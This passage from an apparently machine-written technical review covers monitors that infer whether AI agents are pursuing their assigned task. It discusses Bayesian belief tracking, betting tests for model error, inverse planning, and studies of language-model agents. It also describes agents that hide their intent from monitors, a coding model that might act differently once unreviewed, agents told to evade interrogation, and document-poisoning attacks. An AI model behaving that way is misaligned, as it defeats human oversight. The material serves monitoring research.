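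Kurečka and colleagues then tested the designs on 925 combinations of a simulated system and a model, drawn from 23 environments. They ran each combination 300 times for 10,000 steps, with a 5% limit on false alarms. In each of the 148 combinations where the model was correct or its ranges contained the system, the share of false alarms stayed below 5%.

Detection was measured on the 210,221 runs of wrong models in which an ideal monitor raised an alarm. Using only the model's predicted probabilities, the mixture of strategies missed 5.0% of these runs. The bets based on scores missed 15.8%, and the bets on separate transitions missed 21.5%. In the environments with wind, the mixture detected the error in nearly twice as many runs when it also used positions. Bets on separate transitions did well mainly in small systems that kept returning to the same states.

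These results are good evidence for the guarantee and for the value of informative features. They are weaker evidence about speed on real agents, because every environment was a simulation with visible states and a fixed error. The theory does extend to monitors that see only observations, such as action labels.

A late change is harder to detect because a betting monitor may have lost most of its wealth by the time the model goes wrong. One remedy is to start a new bettor at every step and add up their wealth. This controls how often false alarms occur on average, but it no longer limits the probability of ever having one.

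### Certainty can come before the warning

The model of the monitor with two labels is wrong only if both hypotheses are false. The monitor can bet against each hypothesis separately and raise an alarm once both wealths have reached 20. If either hypothesis is true, the wealth from betting against it reaches 20 in at most 5% of runs, so false alarms also occur in at most 5% of runs.

Suppose the monitor is watching the honest agent whose actions are unusual half the time, and it makes ideal bets based on that rate. Its log-wealth from betting against "on task" grows by 0.087 nats per action and reaches 3.0 nats after about 34 actions. Its log-wealth from betting against "off task" grows by only 0.020 nats per action and takes about 147 actions to reach 3.0 nats. Meanwhile, the monitor's belief moves towards "off task" by 0.067 nats per action, and from even odds it passes 99 to 1 after about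 69 actions. When the warning comes, the monitor's typical odds that the agent is off task are about 18,000 to 1.

| Honest agent's rate of unusual actions | Actions until the false belief passes 99 to 1 | Actions until an ideal bettor rejects both hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 1,110 | 66 |
| 50% | 69 | 147 |
| 55% | 36 | 580 |
| 60% | 24 | never |

The most dangerous errors are the hardest to detect, because the monitor's belief moves fastest when the agent closely resembles the wrong hypothesis. At 60%, the honest agent's labels have exactly the distribution that the model predicts for an off-task agent, so no test of fit can detect the error. Detecting it would require other information about the agent.

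A monitor that has to learn the rate is even slower. If it initially gives equal weight to all possible rates, it needs about 270 actions to reject both hypotheses for the agent with a 50% rate. A realistic prior helps. If the monitor initially assigns a one in 10,000 chance to the agent being off task, the false belief is still only around 65% when the ideal warning comes.

An operator might instead test the whole model at once, including its prior. With that prior, the monitor at first predicts labels almost exactly as the on-task hypothesis does, so ideal bets reject the model after about 34 actions by the honest agent. But the same bets would also reject it after about 17 actions by an off-task agent, because the prior assigns such agents a probability of only one in 10,000. A single alarm therefore can't distinguish a wrong model from a rare event. But if 10% of runs set off the alarm,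 false alarms and off-task agents at the assumed rate cannot explain them all, so either the observation model or the prior must be wrong.

Conversely, a monitor can raise an alarm about an error that doesn't matter. If an on-task agent's rate is 33% instead of the modeled 30%, an ideal bettor would reject the on-task hypothesis after about 1,400 actions, even though the monitor's belief would be correct throughout. Kurečka and colleagues consider it uninformative to monitor a single learned model, because it is almost certainly a little wrong. Betting against a range, such as 25% to 40%, avoids alarms about errors the designer has decided to tolerate.

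### What to do after an alarm

The first step is to find out what changed, because the labels may be at fault. They often come from a language model, which its provider can update without notice. To check for this, Li has the current labeller rescore a fixed set of human-labelled examples at regular intervals. Changes in the agents cannot affect these examples, so a second betting monitor that compares the new scores with the human labels detects only changes in the labeller. In Li's tests, this method correctly identified a new version of the scoring model in all 60 runs. When Li instead made the scoring instructions stricter, it was right in 110 of 120 runs.

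If the labels are sound, the designer can widen the model by adding the new hypothesis to the list and recalculating. The statistician Dennis Lindley called this "the art of extending the conversation", according to *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025). The designer can also use wider ranges, but the worst-case reasoning this involves produces extra false accusations.

A designer who can't name the missing hypothesis can add one called "none of these". Bayes' rule then needs a likelihood for it, and there is no neutral choice. *On Consistent and Calibrated Inference about the Parameters of Sampling Distributions* argues that a hypothesis has no defined probability among all conceivable theories, because nobody can define that class. Henzinger and colleagues suggest a uniform distribution as the reference model when little is known. With two labels, this means 50% for each. The table shows the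 effect of adding this hypothesis, if the monitor divides the rest of its prior equally between "on task" and "off task" and every action provides average evidence:

| Prior for "none of these" | Highest belief in "off task" for the honest agent with a 50% rate | Actions to reach 99 to 1 for an off-task agent with a 60% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | approaches 100% | 24 |
| 1% | 92% | 38 |
| 10% | 65% | 153 |

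The new hypothesis keeps the monitor from becoming falsely certain, but it also delays correct accusations. It does well here partly because its uniform distribution happens to be exactly right for this agent. If the monitor recorded a thousand different commands, a uniform distribution would give each one a probability of 0.1%. Almost any hypothesis that favours common commands, even a badly wrong one, would then predict the agent's actions better. By contrast, a catch-all that learns its frequencies from the run is too flexible. Given enough actions, it can fit nearly any agent, including an off-task agent whose rate is 57% instead of 60%.

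A catch-all hypothesis may be more useful if it covers only one piece of evidence. *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (2024) weighs the evidence for a theory in particle physics and, for each piece of evidence, adds a separate hypothesis that some other, unknown theory explains it. A monitor could likewise include the hypothesis that an agent has some unlisted but harmless reason to access stored passwords. Someone would still have to decide how probable that hypothesis is.

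Refitting the model to the run that set off the alarm is risky. A designer who sees 50 unusual actions in 100 and then adds a hypothesis with a 50% rate has used the same evidence to invent the hypothesis and to support it. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) notes that Bayes' rule doesn't determine how much belief such a hypothesis deserves. Its formal answer is a prior over every computable hypothesis, fixed before any data arrive, but nobody can compute that prior exactly.

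The designer can write down the correction and then test it on new runs. *Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections* (2026) does this by betting on the corrected model against the old one. If honest agents on unfamiliar tasks have a rate of 50%, new runs by agents known to be honest would favour that rate over the old 30% by 20 to 1 after about 34 actions. If the designer expects several rounds of revision, Covington and Miller recommend dividing the total allowance for false alarms among them in advance.

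A monitor that keeps refitting itself to an agent's latest behaviour during a run could also hide its own errors. *Kalman-Inspired Runtime Stability and Recovery in Hybrid Reasoning Systems* (Or, 2026) showed a similar effect in an agent that searched for evidence to answer questions. From the fifth step, its search tool returned results for a different question. When the agent kept adapting without limits, the prediction-error alarm went off in only 7% of 120 episodes, because its predictions soon adjusted to the wrong evidence. When a controller limited adaptation and tried to recover, the alarm went off in 79% of episodes, but prediction errors returned to normal in only 3% of those. The test covered one task and one kind of fault.

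The remaining option is to stop trusting the belief. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists human review, a fallback system and suspension of a feature among the possible responses to an alarm. Under human review, a belief of 99% would no longer shut the agent down automatically. Instead, a person would read the log and could use information that the labels leave out, such as what the task required.

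Reviewers' time limits how many runs a monitor can send them. If the monitor runs a 5% test on each of ten million runs, it could send up to 500,000 to reviewers even when its model is correct. Lowering the false alarm limit to one in 10,000 cuts this to at most 1,000 runs, but raises the wealth needed for an alarm to 10,000. An ideal bettor would then need about 451 actions, instead of 147, to reject both hypotheses for the honest agent with a 50% rate.

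### Building a better model instead

Kruschke argues that the formal test is unnecessary, because analysts already know that their model is wrong and so learn little from a p-value. Instead, they should expand the model to include the structure they suspect, and estimate that structure. In Kruschke's example, a straight line was fitted to 50 data points that appeared to curve upwards. A posterior predictive check based on a measure of curvature gave a p-value of 0.116, which would not usually count as evidence against the line. A larger model with a term for curvature and allowance for outliers estimated that term at 0.23, with a 95% interval from 0.20 to 0.26. The data did come from a curve, so the larger model found an error that the check had missed.

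This is good advice between runs. A model of on-task behaviour that distinguishes debugging from routine work would remove an error that an alarm could only report. But Kruschke first noticed the curve on a plot, and the larger model he chose was exactly the kind that had generated the data. The designer of an agent monitor can't be sure of choosing the right kind of model, and during a live run there may be nobody to look at a plot.

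Gelman and Shalizi describe a study of American voters in which their first model assumed that income had the same effect on voting in every state. Graphs showed that the model didn't fit, so they let the effect vary by state and found that rich and poor voters differed much more in how they voted in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. The improved model also failed when they wanted estimates for separate ethnic groups after the 2008 election. A monitor's designer can expect similar failures when agents get new tools or new kinds of task, and will still need an alarm to detect them.

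## Why is intent harder to infer than a physical state?

Radar can detect an aircraft directly, but a monitor has to infer an agent's goal from the choices recorded in the log. Those choices also depend on what the agent believes, what options it has and how well it plans. The monitor therefore needs a model of how agents turn goals into actions, and mistakes in that model can look like evidence about the goal.

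### Inferring a goal from choices

*Inverse planning* looks for the goal that would make the agent's actions a sensible plan. The designer lists the possible goals. For each goal $\theta$, a planning algorithm computes the value $Q_\theta(x,u)$ of taking action $u$ in situation $x$ and acting well afterwards. The monitor then assumes that better actions are exponentially more probable:

$$P(u\mid x,\theta)=\frac{e^{\beta Q_\theta(x,u)}}{\sum_{u'}e^{\beta Q_\theta(x,u')}}.$$

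Researchers call this the Boltzmann model, or noisy rationality. Here $\beta$ is the *rationality coefficient* and is unrelated to the β-divergence. When $\beta$ is zero, the agent picks actions at random, and when it is large, the agent almost always picks the best one. The formula is an observation model, so Bayes' rule can update the belief in each goal as usual.

Suppose a coding agent's task is to repair a failing test, and the monitor considers two possible goals, repairing the test and collecting passwords. The agent has three possible first actions. Each action's value is minus the number of steps the whole job would take if the agent started with that action, and $\beta$ is 1.

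| First action | Steps if repairing | Steps if collecting | Probability if repairing | Probability if collecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the failing test | 4 | 6 | 67% | 11% |
| Read a configuration file | 5 | 4 | 24% | 79% |
| Search the web | 6 | 6 | 9% | 11% |

Opening the test is evidence, at about 6 to 1, that the agent intends to repair it. Reading the configuration file is evidence, at 3.2 to 1, that the agent intends to collect passwords, so a monitor that started at even odds would give that goal a 76% probability.

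In *Predictive Runtime Monitoring for Mobile Robots using Logic-Based Bayesian Intent Inference*, Yoon and Sankaranarayanan (2021) built a monitor of this kind for mobile robots. They divided a map into cells, labelled some regions, and wrote each possible mission in *temporal logic*, a notation for statements about what happens over time. For example, $\Diamond A\wedge\Box\neg B$ means that the robot eventually reaches region A and never enters region B. In their tests, every labelled region was either a target or forbidden, so five regions gave $2^5=32$ missions. For each mission, an algorithm finds the shortest path that completes it from each neighbouring cell, and the Boltzmann formula turns those path lengths into probabilities. Each mission must be one that a finite path can complete or violate, because no finite path could show that a robot intends to visit a place infinitely often.

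After each update, the monitor keeps 70% of its belief and spreads the other 30% evenly over all 32 missions, so that it can respond when a robot changes its mission. Its belief in any one mission is therefore at most 71% at the start of the next step.

In one example, the robot had to visit two regions and avoid a third. After seven steps the monitor could not distinguish between the possible targets, but by the twelfth step the robot's direction had made the next target clear. Yoon and Sankaranarayanan also tested the monitor on simulated robots and on 277 recorded stretches of people walking around a room. They counted a forecast as correct if it gave the true future position a probability of at least 1%. By that lenient standard, nearly 70% of forecasts made ten steps ahead were correct. The test scored positions, so it doesn't show how often the monitor identified the right mission.

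The method assumes that the monitor has a complete map and that the true mission can be written in the chosen formulas. Yoon and Sankaranarayanan write that if a robot takes an inefficient route, either it isn't rational or the model of its goals is wrong. A belief that covers only missions cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### When a detour looks like another goal

The designer's account of the task may leave out something that matters to the agent. Suppose the failing test loads a setting from the configuration file. Repairing the test would then take four steps if the agent reads that file first and six if it starts with either of the other actions. An agent repairing the test would read the file first 79% of the time, exactly as often as one collecting passwords, so reading it first is not evidence for one goal over the other.

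A monitor without this information still treats the action as 3.2 to 1 evidence that the agent is collecting passwords. If an honest agent faces four such choices and reads a configuration file each time, the monitor's odds that it is collecting passwords rise from even to 107 to 1. A higher $\beta$ makes the mistake worse. At $\beta=3$, which assumes nearly perfect planning, the same four actions count as evidence of about 200,000 to 1.

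The agent's own errors can mislead the monitor in the same way. The Boltzmann model treats poor choices as independent random errors, but an agent that misunderstands a tool will make the same poor choice repeatedly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that repeated suboptimal actions distort inference under this model. People deviate from rationality in systematic ways, and language-model agents probably do too.

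### Tracking confidence in the model

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, proposed a different reading of $\beta$. Their quadcopter had to fly around a walking person, and its model assumed the person would take the shortest route to a known goal. This assumption failed when there was a coffee spill the quadcopter didn't know about. If the goal is five metres ahead, a one-metre step sideways makes the trip about 1.1 metres longer. At $\beta=10$, that step is about 60,000 times less probable than a step forward, but at $\beta=0.05$ it is only about 5% less probable.

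A person who walks around a spill is behaving sensibly, so a low $\beta$ need not mean that the person is irrational. Fisac and colleagues treat it as a sign that the model explains little of what the person is doing, and they call $\beta$ *model confidence*. The robot keeps a belief over about ten values of $\beta$ and updates it after every action. Between actions it moves this belief slightly towards uniform, so that old evidence fades. If the goal is also uncertain, the robot tracks both together:

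$$b_{t+1}(\beta,\theta)\;\propto\;P(u_t\mid x_t;\beta,\theta)\,b_t(\beta,\theta).$$

Its forecasts average over this joint belief. When the person's movements stop fitting the model, the belief shifts to low values of $\beta$, and the forecasts spread out.

The same method could work for the coding agent. Suppose the monitor allows $\beta$ to be 0 or 3 and starts with equal belief in all four combinations of $\beta$ and goal. The agent then searches the web, an action with a probability of about 0.2% under either goal at $\beta=3$ and 33% at $\beta=0$. The monitor's belief that $\beta$ is 3 falls from 50% to 0.7%, its belief about the goal stays at even odds, and its forecast for the next action becomes almost uniform. A monitor that tracked only the goal would have discarded this information. Here $\beta=0$ works much like a catch-all hypothesis with uniform predictions.

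Tracking $\beta$ doesn't help if the unexplained behaviour looks like pursuit of another goal on the list. For example, if the honest agent reads configuration files four times because of the missing setting, the monitor assigns a 98.8% probability to collecting passwords, and its probability that $\beta$ is 3 rises to 97.5%. The wrong goal explains the actions very well, so they give the monitor no evidence that its model is wrong.

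### How confidence differs from a discount

A low $\beta$ weakens the evidence, much as the exponent of a power posterior does. Write $p_\theta(u)$ for the probability of an action at $\beta=1$. The Boltzmann formula is then

$$P(u\mid\beta,\theta)=\frac{p_\theta(u)^{\beta}}{\sum_{u'}p_\theta(u')^{\beta}}.$$

The numerator is the discounted likelihood that a power posterior with exponent $\beta$ would use. The denominator rescales the action probabilities so that they sum to one again, a step that power posteriors leave out. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) uses a continuous version that divides the covariance of a Gaussian forecast by $\beta$, which is the same as raising its density to the power $\beta$ and rescaling it.

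The denominator allows a monitor to learn the exponent $\beta$ by Bayes' rule. Without it, the discounted probability of a discrete action is at most 1, and it always equals 1 when $\beta$ is zero. A monitor that tried to learn $\beta$ from these values would therefore move towards zero, where it ignores all the evidence.

Lowering $\beta$ also spreads out the monitor's forecast under each goal. A power posterior makes the monitor less sure which goal the agent has, but it leaves those forecasts as sharp as before, even when the agent does something that none of the goals explains.

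Unlike an exponent, $\beta$ can change which goal the evidence favours. Suppose the agent faces the choice in the table 14 times, reading the configuration file nine times and opening the test five times. The evidence then favours collecting passwords by about 4 to 1 at $\beta=1$, but repairing the test by about 11 to 1 at $\beta=3$. A lower $\beta$ is therefore not always safer for an honest agent.

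### Tests with walkers and drivers

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated a quadcopter flying past each of them. They compared a robot that tracked $\beta$ with robots that kept it fixed at 0.05 or 10. When the model was complete, all three did about equally well. When people walked around the coffee spill, the tracking robot almost always kept a safe distance and reached its destination sooner than the other two, which both came closer to the person. When people walked to a goal missing from the robot's list, all three kept similar distances, but the tracking robot was several seconds faster.

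These results support tracking $\beta$ over fixing it at an extreme value. They don't show that tracking beats a well-chosen constant, because the experiment didn't include one. The method also assumes that people won't react to the robot, which was always true in the simulations because they replayed recorded walks.

Nakamura and Bansal applied the idea to a neural network that forecasts how cars will move. They picked two cases that were rare in its training data. In each, a self-driving car approached an intersection at 21 metres per second, about 76 kilometres per hour.

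| Other driver's action | Distance from the stop line at which the car detected the danger, tracking confidence | Distance without tracking |
|---|---|---|
| U-turn from the far lane | 52 m | 10 m |
| Driving through a stop sign | 48 m | 6 m |

In both cases, the car stopped in time when it tracked confidence and crashed when it didn't. In the stop-sign case, the network's forecast was poor partly because the cars around the offending driver stayed where they were. The demonstration covers two selected cases, and Nakamura and Bansal tuned the lowest allowed confidence by hand to work well in both.

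Keeping a joint belief over goals and confidence used to be too slow for robots moving at normal speeds. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, March 2026) describes a version that runs on a graphics processor. The program draws 8,192 samples of a goal and a confidence value $\beta$ from the current belief and simulates the person's next steps for all of them in parallel. A forecast for one person took about 8 milliseconds, up to 300 times as fast as a basic version on an ordinary processor.

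Lu and colleagues then ran a robot in a room with up to five people who walked between changing goals. At first the robot was too cautious, because the forecasts filled most of the free space. They fixed this by ruling out fast movement for people who were standing still. They also reset the belief to uniform whenever a person left a goal. A monitor of AI agents might do the same when an agent finishes a subtask. Some near-misses still occurred, which they attribute to tracking errors and mismatches between the model and real behaviour. The experiments showed that the method is fast enough for a real robot but did not measure how much safety it adds.

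### Separating goals from mistakes

Confidence tracking still assumes that the agent is pursuing a goal on the list more or less successfully. Armstrong and Mindermann asked what an observer can learn from behaviour without assuming anything about how well the agent plans. They describe an agent by a reward function $R$, which represents what it wants, and a planner $p$, which turns that reward into a policy $\pi=p(R)$, a rule for choosing an action in every situation. The observer sees only the policy.

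Many combinations fit the same policy. The agent may want nothing and follow the policy whatever the reward. It may want to perform exactly the actions it performs, each for its own sake. Or it may want the opposite of what it seems to want and plan in exactly the wrong way. For this last case, define the planner $-p$ as one that reverses the sign of any reward and then passes it to $p$. Then

$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi.$$

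Since the argument already gives the observer the complete policy, a longer log can't settle the matter.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest of the explanations that fit equally well, as scientists often do, doesn't identify what an agent wants. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing the signs of both adds almost nothing to the program, so an explanation in which the agent pursues a goal is about as simple as one in which it wants the opposite and acts against its own wants. Explanations in which the agent wants nothing, or wants each action for its own sake, are close to the simplest possible. A sensible account of a person is probably longer because it has to record many details of human bias, though the argument for this is informal. All these comparisons assume a reasonable programming language.

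The Boltzmann model has a similar ambiguity, because changing the signs of $\beta$ and all the values leaves every probability the same. A designer who allows only positive $\beta$ assumes that agents do not try to fail. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like this *normative*, meaning that observation alone cannot establish them. They infer that people must share many such assumptions, because people often agree about one another's motives.

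This assumption is easy to accept for AI agents, because developers train them to succeed, but some narrower cases are harder. If an agent deletes the wrong database, for example, the log may fit either a careless agent that is on task or a careful agent that is off task. A monitor can tell them apart only by assuming something about how careless on-task agents are.

### How small errors distort inferred rewards

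Inverse reinforcement learning infers a whole reward function from behaviour instead of choosing from a list of goals, but it still needs a model of how rewards produce behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied the three most common models, including the Boltzmann model. They found that with the Boltzmann model, the inferred rewards rank policies correctly despite any error in $\beta$. Doubling $\beta$ has the same effect on behaviour as doubling every reward, so a wrong $\beta$ changes only the scale of the inferred rewards. A monitor with a fixed list of goals can't offset the error by rescaling rewards, because the scale of each goal's values is fixed too. That is why changing $\beta$ could reverse the verdict on the coding agent.

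Other errors are more damaging. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the distance between the true and inferred rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order. They proved that if the observed behaviour differs even slightly from the model, no continuous model, including Boltzmann's, can guarantee a distance below 1. For example, an agent that slightly prefers option A might choose it 50.1% of the time, while one that slightly prefers B might choose A 49.9% of the time. A tiny error in measuring the behaviour confuses the two, although their preferences are opposite.

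They also proved that any error in the assumed discount rate, the factor $\gamma$ by which an agent values later rewards less, rules out a guarantee below 0.5. At that distance the two rewards are almost unrelated. The proof uses the fact that some changes to the reward have no effect on behaviour. If $\Phi(s)$ is any number attached to state $s$, adding

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ leaves the agent's choices the same, because these terms cancel over the run. They cancel only at the right discount rate. If the algorithm assumes 0.95 and the truth is 0.96, a remainder of $0.01\times\Phi(s')$ is left at each step. Nothing in the behaviour limits the size of $\Phi$, so the remainder can outweigh the true reward. Small errors in the model of how actions change the environment lead to a similar result.

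These theorems are about what can be guaranteed, so they don't show that typical errors are this large. They also depend on a very wide set of candidate rewards. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set might avoid some of the problems, provided the smaller set still contains the true reward. A monitor with only two candidate goals uses a drastically smaller set, which may leave out the true goal.

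### When the agent's beliefs are unknown

An observer who knows what an agent wants may still be unable to predict what it will do in a new situation, because its actions also depend on its beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how much such an observer can predict from the agent's past behaviour. The paper assumes that the agent picks the action with the highest expected value under its own causal model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the effect of every action in the environment where people have observed the agent.

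In one example, a hospital's medical AI chooses between two treatments, and blood pressure also affects the outcome. The hospital then wants to use the AI for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. In the original data, 40% of patients had this level without the drug. The first treatment worked for all of them, and the second worked for half of them, or 20% of all patients.

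The data do not show what the AI believes about the other 60%, whose blood pressure the drug would change. It may believe that the first treatment would work for anywhere between 40% and 100% of all patients, and the second for between 20% and 80%. The first treatment's believed advantage therefore lies between

$$0.4-0.8=-0.4\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1.0-0.2=0.8.$$

Bellot and colleagues give two causal models that fit the data from the original patients perfectly. With one model, the AI would expect the first treatment to succeed for 80% of patients on the drug and the second for 20%, so it would choose the first. With the other, it would expect 40% and 80%, so it would choose the second. No amount of data from the original patients could show which model the AI has.

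An agent's past behaviour can sometimes rule out an action under new conditions, especially if those conditions were already common in the old data. But if the agent learns that something has changed and the observer knows nothing about how it changed, the observer can't rule out any action, whatever the data. The bounds also widen if the agent's beliefs are only approximately correct. If they may be off by 0.1 in total variation distance, the range in the example grows to −0.55 to 0.88. If the observer doesn't know how the agent's real objective relates to the measured one, behaviour gives no useful bound.

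The last case matters most because the monitor is meant to infer the agent's objective. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Anca Dragan, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, describes a coding model whose training rewards changes that reviewers accept. The model might learn to produce good changes, or only to get changes deployed. Both goals can lead to the same behaviour while people review every change, and to different behaviour once the model is allowed to work without review. A high belief in "on task" from reviewed runs is therefore weak evidence of how the model will behave without review.

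### Stronger assumptions and internal evidence

One reply is to add assumptions and test them where possible. A developer can give agents known tasks, measure how often they take detours or make mistakes, and use those rates in the monitor's model. This replaces a guess about the planner with data, but it assumes that agents plan the same way when they are off task. Bellot and colleagues show that observing an agent in several environments or knowing part of the causal structure can tighten their bounds. In the medical example, a trial in which doctors set the patients' blood pressure would help.

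Another approach is to look for evidence of intent inside the agent. When a model plans by writing out its reasoning, people can read the plan, and Dragan considers this case fairly manageable. She is more worried about networks that plan internally without writing anything down. She thinks asking the model directly is promising but not yet reliable, because small changes in wording can reverse the answer.

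The proof that behaviour alone cannot identify a goal covers only the agent's policy, so it does not apply when a monitor also has internal evidence, such as the agent's reasoning. But a monitor that reads this reasoning needs another observation model to estimate how often on-task and off-task agents would write each kind of passage, and that model can also be wrong.

### When the agent chooses the evidence

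All these methods assume that each action has a fixed probability under each goal. An agent that knows about the monitor may choose its actions partly for their effect on the monitor's belief. The probability of an action then depends on the monitor as well as the goal, and frequencies measured on unaware agents may no longer apply. In a milder case, people in Lu and colleagues' experiments often changed how they moved in response to the robot, which made them harder to predict.

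Dragan argues that an agent has a reason to hide what it is doing if it knows people don't want the goal it is pursuing. An agent that wrongly believes its goal is the intended one has no such reason, so people get more chances to notice and correct it. The agents that an operator most needs to detect may therefore have the least informative logs.

Neither discounting nor a betting monitor helps if the agent's labels match those of an on-task agent. A worst-case monitor could allow for off-task agents that behave exactly like honest ones, but then ordinary behaviour would never lower the reported risk. The operator needs evidence outside the agent's control, such as an independent check of the finished work.

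## How do belief trackers perform on language-model agents, and when should they raise an alarm?

Few researchers have tested belief trackers on language models, and most of the tests had easier targets than an agent's intent. The most detailed test tracked whether a model still working on a math problem would get the right answer. Anyone can check that afterwards, and the model has no reason to hide it.

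### Predicting whether an answer will be right

Song and colleagues built a filter with two hidden states, "high reliability" and "low reliability", which stand for reasoning traces that end in a right or a wrong answer. The filter reads a trace in pieces and updates its belief after each one. They gave it several kinds of evidence in turn. One was a single number, such as the model's uncertainty about its next word. Another was a set of text markers found by simple word searches, with "wait" treated as a sign of correction, "double-check" as verification and "maybe" as uncertainty. A third was the cluster that the model's internal activations fell into.

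The filter requires the frequency of each kind of evidence in each state, but Song and colleagues knew only whether each trace's final answer was right. They therefore gave every piece of a trace the same label as the final answer. As a result, a sound early step counts as typical of failure if the trace later fails.

The table compares the filter with simpler methods. The Brier column gives the filter's Brier score minus that of a moving average of the same number, so negative values are better. The other columns give the filter's AUROC minus that of the best simple method, so positive values are better.

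| Problems and model | Brier score, single number | AUROC, single number | AUROC, text markers | AUROC, activation clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, hardest level, DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | −0.156 | +0.017 | +0.110 | +0.062 |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | −0.010 | −0.007 | +0.056 | +0.077 |
| RIMO-N, DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | −0.163 | −0.043 | +0.030 | +0.054 |
| RIMO-N, Qwen3-14B | −0.133 | −0.065 | +0.045 | +0.074 |
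| MATH-500, hardest level, Qwen3-14B | −0.123 | −0.024 | −0.021 | −0.023 |
| AIME 2025, DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | −0.182 | −0.107 | −0.004 | −0.029 |

Filtering a single number improved the Brier score in all six settings but the ranking in only one. Richer evidence improved the ranking in the first four settings but not in the last two. On the hardest MATH-500 problems, the same text markers helped with one model and hurt slightly with another.

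The gains shrank when the rival methods had the same evidence. Song and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on the scores, the trace's length, and the markers or clusters. The markers' advantage on the hardest MATH-500 problems fell from 0.110 to 0.069, and the clusters' advantage on RIMO-N became a small deficit. The filter's Brier score was clearly better than that of a method that only calibrates the latest score in some settings, but it had no clear advantage in several others.

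To test whether the running belief helps, Song and colleagues compared the filter with a version that used only the last observation. The filter ranked traces clearly better in one of eight comparisons, and the other seven differences could have been due to chance. One likely reason is that each observation already summarises the trace so far, which leaves a running belief little to add. A running belief might help more with an agent's log, where each action can bring new evidence, but these experiments don't test that.

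Filtering can improve the Brier score but still leave it poor. In three settings, Song and colleagues took 120 unfinished traces, had the model continue each one four times, and compared the filter's belief with the share of continuations that succeeded. The belief had a better Brier score than the raw signal in all three. But on RIMO-N with DeepSeek-Qwen-14B, its score was 0.247 (lower is better), while a forecast that gave every trace the average success rate of 33% would have scored 0.222 or lower. In that setting, traces with higher beliefs succeeded slightly less often.

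Song and colleagues also used the beliefs to stop bad traces early. On RIMO-N, this saved about half the computation used on wrong answers but also stopped about half the traces that would have succeeded. Stopping half of all traces at random at the start would do about as well. Results were better on the hardest MATH-500 problems, but mostly late in the trace. A filter that combined two kinds of evidence had an AUROC of 0.59 after a quarter of the trace and 0.79 by the end.

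These experiments show that a tracker with a wrong model can still be useful. They don't show how much harm the overlap between observations does, because they didn't include a corrected model for comparison. The test questions also came from the same datasets as the questions used for fitting. Song and colleagues warn against using the scores alone as a safety gate.

### Questioning agents about their intent

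Bot-Mod is a moderator for Moltbook, a social network whose members are AI agents. The hidden state it tries to infer is an agent's intent. In *Moderation by Interrogation*, Al-Lawati, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave it five hypotheses: honest participation, covert promotion of a product, pushing a political position, coaxing out secrets such as passwords, and spam. Bot-Mod forms a starting belief from an agent's post and then asks up to three questions. It can ask how the agent came to write the post and request links and threads that a moderator can check. In the last question, it confidently accuses the agent of serving an outside goal and invites a correction.

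A language model turns an answer into evidence by playing an agent with each intent and computing how probable the actual answer would be, token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). Without adjustment, these probabilities greatly exaggerate the evidence. Al-Lawati and colleagues fitted a discount to 378 labelled posts and comments. The discount cut the evidence from a 200-token answer, the longest allowed, to about 8% of its unadjusted weight. It works like the exponent in Dixon's market filter, but labelled examples determine its size.

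Bot-Mod was overconfident even with this discount. It stops asking questions once its belief reaches 98% that the agent is malicious or 98% that it is honest. It reached that level for about a fifth of the agents and was right about 93% of them. It therefore made at least three times as many errors as its stated beliefs implied.

The test agents were small language models, some of which were given a hidden goal in their instructions. In the seven communities used for fitting, Bot-Mod caught 67% of malicious agents and wrongly flagged 9% of honest ones. In six new communities, it caught 58% and wrongly flagged 7%. When the same language model judged each post without asking any questions, it caught 50% and wrongly flagged 6% in the first seven communities, and caught 54% and wrongly flagged 9% in the new ones.

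Al-Lawati and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the questions. In the new communities, a language model that only read the same answers had about the same overall score, but it flagged 15% of honest agents. The belief update did help against a simple attempt at evasion. When malicious agents in the original communities were instructed to act harmlessly under questioning, the detection rate of the model that read the answers fell from 64% to 53%. Bot-Mod's rose from 67% to 71%, because the agents' abrupt claims of innocence didn't resemble honest participants' answers.

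These tests varied the communities and the agents' behaviour, and another test used simulated social-engineering attacks from a different dataset. None was designed to measure what happens when an agent's true intent is missing from the list. Bot-Mod would assign that agent the closest listed intent, which could be honest participation.

### Memory without explicit probabilities

Singh, Pahuja and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Intent is a Latent Variable*, protected agents that search documents and call tools before answering a question. The hidden state they track is whether someone is trying to manipulate the agent. At five checkpoints between the user's question and the final answer, GPT-4o reads the new material and rewrites a short note about how suspicious the run looks so far. This note serves as the belief, but it isn't a probability, so the tests couldn't measure its calibration.

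Memory made a large difference. When the agent retrieved poisoned documents, attacks succeeded 77% of the time without any defence, 57% when the five checkpoints judged their material separately, and 30% when they shared the note. The exact size of the gain is uncertain, because in the main test the same kind of attack succeeded 16% of the time against the full defence.

Singh and colleagues point out that five identical checks without memory can be no better than one, because a filter that misses a poisoned document once may miss it every time. A tracker that multiplies likelihoods could make the opposite mistake by counting one suspicious document as five pieces of evidence.

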